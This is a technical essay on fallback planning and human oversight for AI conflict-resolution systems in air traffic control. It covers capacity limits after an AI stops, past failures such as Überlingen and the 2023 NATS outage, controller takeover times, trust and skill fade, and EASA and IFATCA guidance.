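When a monitor takes an AI out of use, a fallback way of working has to start while the aircraft keep moving. The fallback is safe only if it can handle the traffic in the sector at that moment. Losing the AI rarely causes difficulty if it only gave advice on the usual amount of traffic, but it does if the AI let the sector accept more aircraft, because the extra aircraft are still there after it stops.

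European Regulation 2017/373 requires service providers to have contingency plans for events that seriously degrade or interrupt their services. It does not specify how much traffic a fallback must carry, so each provider has to work that out for its own sectors.

### From a simpler tool to stopping departures

The table lists six fallbacks, from mildest to most severe, for a hypothetical sector that can hold 18 aircraft when an AI resolves conflicts and sends the clearances itself, and 12 when a controller works by hand. The numbers are illustrative, and a provider would find its own in simulations with controllers.

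| Fallback | Start it when | Equipment and staff | Traffic it can carry | End it when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler tool | The AI stops or answers late, but position data are good | Conventional conflict software that runs separately from the AI, and the usual controller | 15 aircraft | The AI has stayed within its limits for a set time and engineers know what went wrong |
| Advisories only | The AI's proposals still pass their checks, but the data link or the automatic sending of clearances is faulty | Voice radio, and a controller with time to check each proposal | 14 aircraft | The link and the automatic functions pass a test |
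| Manual control | Neither the AI nor the simpler tool is reliable | Radar, radio, telephone lines, conflict alert and a controller in current practice, with a colleague to plan and coordinate | 12 aircraft | A tool has passed its tests and the controller has time for a handover |
| Traffic limits | The sector holds, or will soon hold, more than the present mode can carry | Flow staff in contact with neighbouring sectors and the Network Manager | 1.2 entries a minute, which keeps the sector at 12 | Forecast traffic fits the restored mode |
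| Closing the sector to new traffic | Limits would act too slowly, or radar or radio is failing | Neighbours with room to hold or reroute aircraft, and a controller for those still inside | No new aircraft | The count is below the manual limit and the equipment is stable |
| Stopping departures | So many sectors are affected that neighbours cannot take the traffic | A national or European flow unit, and airports with room for waiting aircraft | No new flights, but every airborne flight still needs control | Systems are stable and flow staff have a plan for releasing flights in stages |

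The aircraft limits depend on how much attention each flight needs. If aircraft spend ten minutes in the sector and a controller can handle 12 at once by hand, each one takes up to 50 seconds of the controller's time. A simpler tool that cuts this to 40 seconds raises the limit to 15, and the AI cuts it to 33 seconds, which raises the limit to 18.

Staff cannot always start with the mildest fallback. False satellite positions would corrupt the simpler tool's output as badly as the AI's, so the controller would have to work manually from radar, with wider spacing. Advisories do not help when the AI's choice of clearance is in doubt. Traffic limits and sector closure are used alongside manual control, because someone still has to look after the aircraft inside the sector.

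Manual control also depends on equipment that can fail. On 11 November 2003, all the workstations in Zurich's en-route and approach centres lost their radar picture (Swiss Federal Aircraft Accident Board, *Final Report No. 1887*). Without radar, controllers must separate aircraft using the positions and times that pilots report. This requires much larger gaps between aircraft, so a limit on manually handled traffic that was measured with radar no longer applies.

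Flow management has less disruptive fallbacks because its errors take longer to cause harm. If a model that forecasts sector traffic stops working, flow staff can return to the older forecast and leave a larger margin for error. For a sector that can accept 40 flights an hour, they might plan for 36 instead of 38. Two more flights an hour then wait on the ground or take another route, and no controller has to resolve a conflict in a hurry.

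### The capacity trap

Suppose the AI stops when the sector holds 18 aircraft, each of which spends ten minutes there. The number of aircraft in a sector equals the entry rate multiplied by the time each one spends there, so 1.8 aircraft enter and 1.8 leave every minute. If each aircraft needs 50 seconds of the controller's attention without the AI, the controller has 15 minutes of work to do in every ten. Manual control is not a safe fallback until the number of aircraft has fallen to 12.

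One response is to cut entries to 1.2 a minute, the rate that keeps the sector at 12 aircraft in the long run. Aircraft that entered before the cut continue to leave at 1.8 a minute for the first ten minutes, so the count falls by only 0.6 a minute and takes ten minutes to reach 12. If neighbouring sectors stop sending aircraft instead, the count falls by 1.8 a minute and reaches 12 in about 3.3 minutes.

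Neither response takes effect immediately. Someone has to call the neighbouring sectors, whose controllers have to find room for aircraft they were about to hand over. An aircraft at 480 knots covers 24 nautical miles in three minutes, so aircraft closest to the boundary will cross it regardless. The table adds a three-minute delay, during which the sector stays at 18 aircraft. It measures overload in aircraft-minutes, where one aircraft above the limit for one minute counts as one.

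| Response | Delay | Time to reach 12 aircraft | Overload (aircraft-minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut entries to 1.2 a minute | None | 10 minutes | 30 |
| Cut entries to 1.2 a minute | 3 minutes | 13 minutes | 48 |
| Stop entries | None | 3.3 minutes | 10 |
| Stop entries | 3 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 28 |

The delay almost triples the overload when entries stop, so a faster telephone call may be worth more than a better backup tool.

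Reopening the sector also needs care. If neighbours resume sending aircraft at 1.8 a minute as soon as the count reaches 12, the count stays there at first because aircraft are still leaving at the same rate. About ten minutes after the closure began, departures pause because no aircraft entered during the closure, and the count climbs back to 18 within 3.3 minutes. If neighbours resume at 1.2 a minute, the count dips to eight and then settles at 12.

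These calculations also hold only if neighbouring sectors can help. When a sector stops entries for 3.3 minutes, its neighbours must keep six aircraft they had expected to hand over. If half of the sector's traffic leaves through a neighbour that has also closed, only 0.9 aircraft a minute can leave, and the sector takes 6.7 minutes to get down to 12 aircraft, even with no delay. If the same AI fails in every sector at once, moving aircraft between sectors does not reduce the total, which falls only as flights land.

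Stopping departures takes longest to reduce traffic in a sector far from any airport. If the nearest airport is 30 minutes' flying time away, 54 aircraft are already on their way when the stop begins. The stop keeps that number from growing, but someone else has to handle the aircraft already in the air.

### Three failures of conventional systems

The following three failures involved conventional equipment and ordinary working practices and were not caused by AI, but they show how fallbacks perform when needed.

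On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Controllers in Zurich were handling both aircraft in a fallback mode while technicians changed the sector layout. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau BFU, found that the work had removed the visual conflict alert and the direct telephone lines to other centres. One controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. He was dealing with a delayed arrival at Friedrichshafen and noticed the conflict too late to maintain separation. The Tupolev's crew then followed his instruction to descend, although their collision-avoidance system had ordered a climb.

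On 28 August 2023, NATS lost automatic processing of flight plans in the UK. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traced the failure to one flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Its plan included Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which shares the code DVL with Deauville in France. The software matched the code to the wrong place and calculated that the flight would leave UK airspace before entering it. It then disconnected itself, as its designers intended, to keep corrupt data away from controllers. The backup received the same plan and also disconnected, so both systems had stopped about 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

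On 13 November 2026, the FAA stopped departures across the United States for four and three-quarter hours. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that it was the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years. Connection attempts had flooded the FAA's telecommunications network and made radar and radio unstable at 17 of the 22 en-route centres.

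Accounts of the cause differ. FAA head Bryan Bedford testified that a technician had forced through a router installation in Arkansas despite a flaw in the fibre-optic line (Associated Press, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026). The network contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent switch from copper to fibre made worse (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). Neither explanation involves AI, and the FAA said that its planning tool SMART had nothing to do with the outage (*FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*, published by Halldale Group).

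### Backups that fail for different reasons

The UK's main and backup systems were in separate rooms and had separate power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told the Civil Aviation Authority's review panel that the backup was mainly there for hardware failures. It could do little about an input that the software could not handle. A second server running the same AI model has the same weakness.

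The software had processed more than 15 million flight plans without meeting this combination of conditions, so its record gave no warning of the failure. By the 3/p rule, 15 million successes show only that the failure rate is below one in 5 million plans. At a busy 800 plans an hour around the clock, that could still mean a failure every 260 days.

Using different software in the primary and backup systems would reduce the risk that both fail for the same reason. NATS does this for its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar, but said that development, integration and safety assurance make it expensive. Neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of any provider that does it for flight-plan processing. The panel recommended that NATS review its policy and explain, with evidence, which systems have different software in the backup and which do not.

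A cheaper protection is to keep the backup from receiving an input that has stopped the main system. Frequentis Comsoft agreed in hindsight that the designers should have done this, but pointed out that losing a flight plan could corrupt later messages about the same flight. NATS objected that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty. The panel still concluded that the design should have included a way to set such data aside.

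The same choice arises in conflict resolution. If the AI cannot process one aircraft, it could hand that aircraft to the controller and continue with the other 17. This leaves the controller with far less work than a full shutdown would. Handing over one aircraft is safe only if the AI still treats it as traffic to avoid and the fault is confined to that aircraft. If either is in doubt, the whole sector has to switch to the fallback mode.

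Bedford told Congress that, in the American failure, the installation had set off a cascade on a backup copper line. Controllers at times reported trouble on their main and backup lines. The network stabilized after L3Harris blocked two sites, the one in Arkansas and a radar site in Texas. The FAA then disabled the broadcast function on the routers there and on about 60 similar ones. A fallback that uses the same network as the AI could fail in the same way, even if its software is different.

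At Überlingen, maintenance was the common cause of two outages. That night's work removed the visual alert, which might have shown the controller the conflict, and the telephone lines on which others could have warned him. The bypass telephone was defective, and the controller lost time trying to reach Friedrichshafen on it.

Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, received their own conflict alert at 21:33:24. They began calling Zurich 12 seconds later and tried eleven times. The BFU calculated that Zurich had until 21:33:49 to order the Tupolev to descend in time to maintain separation, but the order came a minute after that. If the first call had gone through, Zurich would have had 13 seconds to meet that deadline and almost two minutes before the collision.

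Besides running an AI and its fallback on separate computers, engineers should list everything the two share, including position data, trajectory predictions, networks, software versions and maintenance work, and test what happens when each shared item fails. They should also test the backup immediately before switching off the main system. Installing a model update on one server first, while the other keeps the old version, protects against errors the update introduces but not against errors that both versions contain.

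### Traffic limits based on the fallback

The UK fallback was safe because NATS cut traffic to a level it could handle. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from the failure. But staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with the 700 to 800 processed automatically in a typical busy hour. Swanwick, the larger of the two UK centres, had seven terminals for this work, so at that rate each plan took roughly seven minutes of terminal time. Prestwick also had terminals, but its staff were not trained to enter full plans.

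The controllers' system held flight data for the next four hours, which gave NATS time to respond. The data grew less accurate as flights changed speed, route or level, and NATS estimated that manual updates could keep up for only about two hours. At 11:00, more than two hours after the failure, flow managers limited traffic to 360 flights an hour. They cut the limit to 60 at 12:20 and to 30 at 13:00.

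The final limit was half the nominal rate of manual entry because staff also had to update flights already in the air. Airlines make more changes during a disruption as they look for other routes and times, adding to the work. A fallback capacity measured on an ordinary day will therefore be higher than what staff can handle during a disruption.

These restrictions covered departures from Europe and neighbouring regions, but not flights from farther away or aircraft already in the air. A departure limit may therefore not reduce all the traffic entering an AI sector that receives transatlantic flights.

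The Überlingen collision shows that an aircraft count alone can be a poor basis for a traffic limit. Traffic was light enough for one controller to rest, but three aircraft needing attention at once were too many for the other, who was working alone at two workstations with telephone lines missing. Zurich's fallback rules raised minimum radar separation from 5 to 7 nautical miles but did not address those conditions. The two aircraft were closing at about 710 knots, so the extra 2 miles added about ten seconds. Rules for a fallback mode should specify the staff and equipment on which its traffic limit depends.

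For an AI sector, the provider can work back from the fallback to the number of aircraft it may accept:

maximum aircraft with AI = M / (1 − (S − D) / T)

M is the manual limit, T is the time each aircraft spends in the sector, and D is the delay before entries stop. S is how long the existing clearances will keep aircraft apart without further instructions. The formula requires the count to fall to M before that time runs out, and applies when S is longer than D but by less than T. With a manual limit of 12, ten minutes in the sector and clearances that are good for five minutes, it gives these limits:

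| Delay before entries stop | Maximum aircraft with AI |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20 |
| 2 minutes | 17 |
| 3 minutes | 15 |
| 4 minutes | 13 |
| 5 minutes or more | 12 |

If closing the sector takes three minutes, a provider that wants to accept 18 aircraft needs clearances that remain safe for at least 6.3 minutes. It could require this of the AI and check it with the technical safety measure that Project Bluebird is developing. But longer-lasting clearances reserve more airspace, which may use up some of the capacity the AI was meant to add.

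These limits are optimistic. At 15 aircraft, four or five more enter during a three-minute delay, and the controller has to handle them too. The manual limit may also be lower for someone who has been supervising an AI than for someone who has been working the traffic. The formula can rule out unsafe limits, but only simulations with controllers can show that a limit is justified.

When the UK Civil Aviation Authority chose which system changes to audit, it did not ordinarily consider how much a fallback would reduce capacity, provided that the fallback was safe. The review panel recommended that the authority give capacity enough weight. When an AI raises a sector's traffic limit, regulators cannot assess safety and capacity separately, because too much traffic makes the fallback unsafe.

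### Rehearsals and a tested time to switch

Controllers can rehearse the change to fallback in a simulator. A useful rehearsal starts with the sector at its AI limit, stops the AI without warning and continues until the number of aircraft falls to the manual limit. It should include the people in neighbouring sectors, because their response determines much of the delay.

The provider should base the traffic limit on slow switches, not average ones. Suppose closing the sector takes two minutes on average, but five minutes in one rehearsal out of 20. In the example above, a two-minute closure would allow 17 aircraft, but a five-minute closure would allow only 12. By the 3/p rule, the provider would need about 300 rehearsals without a late switch to show that fewer than one switch in 100 is late. A provider with many similar sectors could pool their results if the teams and procedures are comparable.

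Rehearsals also reveal problems that calculations leave out. During the UK failure, the telephone conference system that NATS used to brief airlines and airports could not cope with the demand. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel thought that realistic testing should have exposed this. It recommended that the whole aviation sector regularly rehearse major failures, which it described as common practice in other industries.

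The instructions Zurich's staff had for the work on the night of the Überlingen collision did not explain which functions they would lose in fallback mode. A memorandum listed the affected systems but omitted the telephone lines and did not state explicitly that the visual conflict alert would be missing. Neighbouring centres did not know about the work. Zurich had assigned two extra people to help that night, but the controller did not know what they were there for. When an AI stops, the controller's display should list which functions have been lost and which still work, and neighbouring sectors should receive the same list automatically.

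The length of a fallback also matters, since traffic stays limited until the system is repaired. In the UK, the engineer who could restart the system was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. Restarting did not help, because the faulty plan was still first in the queue and stopped the system again at every reconnection. NATS did not call the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, until more than four hours after the failure began. The company estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

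NATS calculated that having such engineers on site at all times would take 102 more staff and cost between £11.5 million and £16.9 million a year. The panel accepted that this might not be justified, but saw a case for it in the busy summer months. An AI supplier's engineers may be the only people who understand both the model and its connections to other systems. The provider therefore needs to agree with the supplier how quickly it can reach them, and rehearsals should include calling them.

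The American case involved a planned change. Technicians had failed to install the Arkansas router on 21 October. They tried again on 13 November, and about 3,500 aircraft were in the air by the time the FAA stopped departures. All of them landed safely because some radar and radio channels still worked. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy later told Congress that his department needs to watch its contractors more closely, according to the Associated Press' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026). A provider can also reduce the risk by making changes to an AI or its network when traffic is already below the manual limit, and by having a tested way to undo them.

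### Giving up capacity for the sake of the fallback

Holding traffic to the manual limit gives up all the capacity that the AI adds. In the example, the sector could accept 108 flights an hour with AI and 72 without, so the provider would forgo 36 flights an hour to guard against failures that may take up a few hours a year. The AI could still reduce workload, delays and fuel use, but an airline waiting for a slot would see little of that benefit.

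The UK review partly supports this objection. NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to process 80 percent of the usual flight plans by hand during the busiest seven months. It also expected that much manual typing to introduce unacceptable errors. The failure of August 2023 affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and its total cost was probably between £75 million and £100 million. The extra staff would have paid for themselves only if they prevented a failure of that size every seven to nine years. The panel agreed that a full manual replacement was not justified, but asked NATS to look for cheaper ways to keep more traffic moving.

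That argument applies well to flow management and flight-plan processing, where stored data gives staff hours to reduce traffic. It is much weaker for conflict resolution, where they have only minutes. A delay in imposing limits cost airlines and passengers money in 2023, but the same delay in a sector with 18 aircraft and no AI could lead to a loss of separation.

False alarms can also overload the controller, because they trigger the fallback when the AI has not failed. The medium monitor setting in the earlier example caused 280 fallbacks a year, most of them false alarms. If a quarter of these came when the sector was full, the controller would face too many aircraft 70 times a year, for 6.3 minutes each time, or more than seven hours in total. A provider that wants the extra capacity needs a monitor with very few false alarms as well as a reliable AI.

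Standby staff could also preserve some of the benefit. A second team could split the sector in two, leaving each controller with nine aircraft. One standby team for each sector would cost nearly as much as splitting the sectors permanently. One team for five sectors would be far cheaper, but would be little use if the AI failed in all five at once, as could happen after a faulty update. The American outage affected 17 centres at the same time.

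Using the AI only in quiet periods, as Maastricht plans for some night traffic, avoids having too many aircraft to handle manually, but it can leave too few controllers to take over. If the provider sends controllers to rest when traffic is light, fewer remain at their desks and the manual limit falls. In Zurich in 2002, the second controller on duty was in a lounge out of calling distance.

A reasonable compromise is to start at the manual limit and raise it only as far as tested closure times allow. In the example, a provider that can reliably stop entries within three minutes could try 15 aircraft, or 90 flights an hour, which keeps half of the extra capacity. Going further would require faster coordination with neighbouring sectors or longer-lasting clearances. If several neighbouring sectors use the same AI, their limits should also allow for it failing in all of them at once, which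 would leave none of them able to take traffic from the others.

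## The controller as supervisor and fallback

Limiting traffic helps only if the controller can take over when the AI stops. The example risk budget is also based on the assumption that a controller who approves the AI's clearances will catch 99 of every 100 dangerous ones. If controllers catch only 90, the AI can be allowed only one dangerous error per 100,000 flight hours, instead of one per 10,000.

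These assumptions cannot yet be tested against operational experience. Carvell and colleagues noted in January 2026 that no system in operation makes controllers' decisions for them. The evidence comes from simulators, often with students acting as controllers.

Collecting better evidence in live traffic would be slow. If the AI makes one dangerous error per 10,000 flight hours, a controller who handles an average of ten aircraft at a time encounters one every 1,000 hours at the desk, or roughly once a year. Showing that controllers miss fewer than one in 100 would require them to catch about 300 errors in a row, which would take 300 controller-years. Controllers also get almost no practice at catching errors this rare.

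### How long a takeover takes

In a takeover, the controller has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide on a correction and transmit it, and the pilot then has to respond. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a general framework for human oversight, the right information has to reach the overseers, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority and skill to act, and an action that will still work in the time left.

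That time is shorter than it looks. In the earlier example, a wrong clearance leaves two airliners head-on at the same level, 40 miles and two and a half minutes apart. If one climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, it needs 30 seconds to gain 1,000 feet and must do so before the aircraft are 5 miles apart, so the climb has to start within about 100 seconds of the error. If one turns 20 degrees instead, it must turn while they are still about 29 miles apart to pass 5 miles clear, which leaves 42 seconds even if the turn itself takes no time.

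The table compares two controllers. One has been working the traffic and receives an alert, while the other has been supervising an AI and receives no alert. The times in the table are illustrative.

| Step | Working controller, with an alert | Supervising controller, no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Understand | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Decide | 4 seconds | 10 seconds |
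| Transmit and hear the readback | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Pilot starts the manoeuvre | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| **Total** | **32 seconds** | **90 seconds** |

The working controller has time for either a turn or a climb. For the supervising controller, the turn comes 48 seconds too late, but the climb has 10 seconds to spare. On the night of the Überlingen collision, the controllers in Karlsruhe started telephoning Zurich 12 seconds after their conflict alert. This real case supports the first column, where the first three steps also total 12 seconds, although the Karlsruhe controllers knew from the alert where to look.

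Noticing is the least predictable step, because without an alert there is no limit on how long it can take. Understanding takes longer for a supervisor, who has to work out the AI's plan as well as where the aircraft are. The last two steps depend less on the AI, although a busy radio frequency or a misheard instruction can lengthen them.

The ground conflict alert could help the supervising controller notice AI errors sooner. But if the controller notices them only when the alert sounds, the controller and the alert no longer count as separate barriers in the risk budget, and the permitted AI error rate falls a hundredfold.

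### Experiments with aids that fail

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers with an aid that helped them detect conflicts. The simulated traffic followed a concept called free flight, which would let pilots choose their own heading, altitude and speed and give them the main responsibility for separation. Controllers would then be closer to supervisors than they are today.

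In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it. The same kind of aid can therefore help overall but do harm when it is wrong. A result for one conflict does not give a general rate of missed errors, so it cannot confirm or replace the 0.01 in the risk budget.

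More automation seems to make the problem worse. General Aviation News (2009) reported on an experiment in which Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic simulator with four levels of automation. When the system failed, those who had worked with more automation were less able to detect collisions. Sethumadhavan explained that heavy automation leaves controllers out of the decisions, which makes it hard for them to take back control.

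Recent experiments are larger or more realistic, but rarely both. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes a simulation with 204 undergraduates at the University of Western Australia, half with a lower degree of automation and half with a higher one. Large groups make it easier to compare designs, but students lack a controller's trained habit of scanning the traffic and have not spent years using a tool that almost never fails. It is hard to know whether they would be better or worse than controllers at catching a rare error.

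*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* used a realistic en-route sector from ENAC, the French civil aviation university. The sector held more than 15 aircraft on average, with up to three conflicts at once. Participants worked for eight minutes with high automation, eight with today's tools and eight with high automation that malfunctioned. This is a demanding test of workload, but a 24-minute exercise cannot reproduce the boredom of a quiet night shift, and the malfunctions came after 16 minutes, whereas in real operations they might come after a year.

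NASA's Ames Research Center ran three simulations in which software took over the task of keeping aircraft separated. They covered how much automation a given traffic level needs, abnormal events as seen from the cockpit and the ground, and long runs with storms in the sector. These simulations are closer to automatic conflict resolution than experiments with a detection aid. Even so, participants in a study of abnormal events have reason to expect one, unlike a controller on an ordinary shift.

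### Over-trust and under-trust

Over-trust means relying on an AI more than its performance justifies. It can lead a controller to accept a wrong clearance without examining it, which EASA calls an error of commission. EASA expects such errors to become more likely as a system moves from Level 1B to 2A and then 2B. In an error of omission, the controller leaves a task undone, such as telling the next sector about a changed level, because they believe the AI is doing it.

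EASA also expects slips to matter more, because people will have to acknowledge and approve more outputs. At 72 flights an hour and two clearances per flight, a controller would approve a clearance every 25 seconds and could easily start doing so without thinking.

Fear of legal liability may also push controllers to accept a system's advice when they doubt it. *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) sets out the views of the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA). Under IFATCA's policy, controllers are not responsible when a system's advice on resolving a conflict results in a loss of separation. But the federation expects that a controller who ignored the advice and then lost separation would in practice be held liable.

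Under-trust means rejecting good advice. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying* describes experiments in which controllers received advice based on their own earlier solutions but believed it came from automation. They rejected it in 25 percent of cases. This looks like prejudice against machines, though some controllers may have changed their minds about how to solve the conflict.

MAHALO, a European research project, tested whether controllers accept advice that matches their own style. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues) reports simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an AI agent that did the routine work and proposed headings to resolve conflicts. The advice imitated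 either the individual controller or the group, or came from an optimiser that ignored controllers' preferences.

| Simulation | Advice that controllers agreed with most |
|---|---|
| Italy, first conflict | Optimised, ahead of both personal and group |
| Italy, second conflict | No clear overall difference |
| Sweden, first conflict | Personal and optimised, both ahead of group |
| Sweden, second conflict | Personal and group, both ahead of optimised |

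Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. The Swedish results mostly support this, but the first Italian conflict contradicts it. The optimisers differed, which partly explains the discrepancy. The Italian one turned an aircraft early, with a target separation of about 7 miles, while the Swedish one acted later, with a target of more than 10. Controllers responded better to optimised advice when its margin was close to the one they would have chosen.

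The personal advice was also not fully tailored to each controller. The researchers had too little data to train a stable model for each person, so they looked for patterns in six solutions to each conflict. Most controllers were inconsistent in which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it and how much room they left, which could also explain why some of the 25 percent rejected their own solutions.

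Greater acceptance does not necessarily make the system safer. MAHALO measured whether controllers agreed with the advice, not whether they caught unsafe advice. A model that copies a controller's habits may also miss the hazards that controller tends to miss, and the controller will be less inclined to question the result. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that controllers in MAHALO were reluctant to act on the system's output without inspecting it. The risk budget depends on this caution, but each inspection takes time. If a sector's traffic limit is based on controllers accepting most proposals quickly, a careful controller will be overloaded.

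### Losing the picture and losing the skill

Situation awareness, which controllers often call "the picture", means knowing where the aircraft are, what each has been cleared to do and what will happen next. A controller can lack it even without trusting the AI too much. A controller who suspects a clearance is wrong still needs the picture to see which other aircraft a correction would affect.

A controller who is only monitoring can lose their mental picture of the traffic within minutes. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring because they cannot sustain their attention. When one controller relieves another, the outgoing controller explains the traffic and any plans for it, but an AI that has just crashed cannot do this. The system should therefore keep a list of the AI's pending actions on separate equipment, so that the controller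 can at least see which aircraft were still waiting for an instruction to turn.

Manual skill fades over months or years, and a briefing cannot restore it. In a laboratory simulation, people who were better at detecting conflicts by hand responded faster and more accurately when automation failed. But skill left much of the variation in their performance unexplained, so a highly skilled controller may still miss an error. No working controller yet supervises an AI that makes their decisions, so it is unknown how quickly controllers would lose their skill if they did.

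The concern is much older than machine learning. IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group (JCHMS)* (2024) traces it to Paul Fitts, who in 1951 foresaw that operators' practical skill would decline. It also cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution becomes. The machine handles the easy cases, and the operator, who now gets less practice, handles the ones that nobody could automate.

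Refresher training can slow the loss of skill in controllers who learned to manage traffic manually. Those who join after an AI takes over the routine work may never become as skilled. Their initial training would have to include enough manual practice to build the skill, and their instructors would need to have kept up their own manual skills.

### The air traffic case in the human-oversight framework

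Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to air traffic control as one of four examples. They describe AI that predicts traffic and trajectories, detects conflicts and recommends solutions. They divide oversight of it among three groups. Controllers and their supervisors watch it in real time. Experienced controllers, safety engineers and developers study its logs to find recurring errors. Compliance staff, who can suspend a system, check that the organisation follows the rules.

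Under this scheme, a controller who doubts a recommendation can override or modify it, ask a pilot or supervisor for confirmation, or switch off the function and return to manual procedures. Both controllers and supervisors may disable a malfunctioning system.

In the example, real-time oversight may fail because the controller's and supervisor's responsibilities are unclear, or because controllers have too much work. These problems can combine when a busy controller assumes that the supervisor is monitoring the AI's performance across all sectors, while the supervisor assumes that each controller would report a problem. If the AI makes one odd recommendation in each of five sectors, each controller may dismiss it as an isolated mistake.

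Controllers could be required to report every AI recommendation that would have caused a loss of separation, and supervisors could be required to act after a set number of reports. Reporting must take only a few seconds, or controllers will skip it when traffic is heavy, which may be when the AI makes most of its errors.

The example is too optimistic in two ways when applied to an AI that makes decisions. First, the AI in the example can work autonomously, so controllers need not simulate flight paths in their heads, but they must still recognise when a recommendation departs from what they would expect. Controllers who have stopped simulating the traffic have fewer expectations to compare a recommendation with. Second, according to the example, oversight is almost never infeasible in air traffic control. That record comes from controllers who make the decisions themselves, so it is weak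 evidence of how well they would supervise an AI.

Gaube and colleagues warn in their general discussion that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A controller who has 20 seconds to veto a clearance while watching 15 other aircraft would be in that position.

### EASA's objectives for errors and failures

EASA's 2024 guidance contains nine objectives on how a system should handle human error and its own failures. They apply to the design, so the developer has to show that the system meets them.

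Under objectives HF-26 to HF-30, the design should make user errors less likely, tolerate those that still occur, give the user a chance to detect them and report any that the system finds. HF-27 covers errors in teamwork between people and AI, by analogy with crew resource management training for flight crews. Developers should make clear which tasks belong to the AI and which to the user. If an AI replaces one of two people who check each other's work, the new procedure must be at least as effective as the old one. En-route controllers often work in pairs, so this requirement could be hard to meet.

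HF-27 also calls for trials showing that the AI's representation of the situation matches the user's awareness of it. This is reasonable as a check on the display, but during operation a mismatch may be the only sign that the AI or the user is wrong. The system should therefore show mismatches without assuming which of them is wrong.

Under objectives HF-31 to HF-34, the system should diagnose a failure, tell the user what has happened, propose a solution, help to carry it out and keep a log. The anticipated means of compliance include backup procedures, a forecast of when normal service will return and a way to get help. In the first minute of a takeover, a controller mainly needs to know which functions have been lost and which aircraft to deal with first. The other information belongs on the supervisor's display.

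These objectives work best for failures that the system can recognise. If an AI issues a wrong clearance with high confidence, it detects no failure, so the controller receives no message. Under HF-33, the AI is supposed to propose a solution and carry it out once the user confirms, but if the AI caused the failure, a separate program should propose the solution. None of the nine objectives sets a maximum time for a takeover, so a service provider has to derive one from its own traffic.

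### Remedies and the evidence for them

Evidence that **explanations** help controllers supervise AI is weak. MAHALO showed its advice as a line on the display, then with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and then with both the diagram and a written reason. The added information had no significant overall effect on how controllers responded, though they tended to agree with the advice less. Westin and colleagues suggest that controllers could see the intended margin more clearly and object to it if they preferred another. They argue that an explanation should help people judge the advice, whether or not they then accept it. That is the right aim for safety, but showing that explanations achieve it would require an experiment with deliberately unsafe advice. A controller who has to take over quickly may also have no time to read an explanation.

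**Attention prompts** have some experimental support. In a simulation with 192 participants, the software that resolved conflicts failed once. Some participants also had a simpler aid that highlighted conflicts and kept working after the failure. They noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than the others, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower. Twenty-four seconds is more than half the time available for a turn in the earlier example. The benefit depends on the simpler aid not using the resolver's predicted trajectories.

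Regular manual sessions give controllers practice, which is worthwhile because manual skill is linked to faster intervention. The sessions have to take place at traffic levels that a person can handle, so they do not prepare controllers for a sector that the AI has filled beyond that level. A provider could schedule them at moderately busy times, since an hour of manual control with three aircraft gives controllers little practice.

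**Adaptive automation** shifts tasks between people and software as the workload changes. In one set of trials, people performed better in manual periods that came after software had gathered and analysed information for them. This suggests that controllers can take over more easily from software that provides information than from software that makes decisions. A drawback is that each shift is a small handover. If software returns tasks to the controller whenever traffic is light, the controller also needs to know at every moment who is responsible for what.

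**Failure drills** could provide the missing figure for how often controllers overlook an AI error. Suppose a centre with 300 controllers hides one dangerous clearance in each controller's annual simulator training. It would collect 300 cases in one year, which live traffic would take 300 controller-years to produce. The drills would underestimate the miss rate, because people expect trouble in a simulator. But if controllers still missed 10 percent of the errors, the provider would know that a safety case assuming a 1 percent miss rate was wrong.

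Training should also cover the AI. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) found that controllers continuously assess how much they can trust colleagues, institutions and tools. It recommends teaching controllers the strengths and limitations of AI agents and protecting their expertise. Specific lessons are likely to be more useful than general ones. For example, a controller who knows that an AI misjudges the climb of heavy aircraft in warm air can watch for those flights.

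### IFATCA's position and the case for good aids

IFATCA wants AI to support controllers' decisions and never to replace them. Under its policy, controllers should always be able to manage their airspace safely when tools fail, and their responsibility should shrink as automation grows and their ability to intervene declines. IFATCA also calls for refresher training at least once a year. If a provider does not offer enough training to maintain skills, IFATCA wants traffic reduced to a level controllers can handle after a failure.

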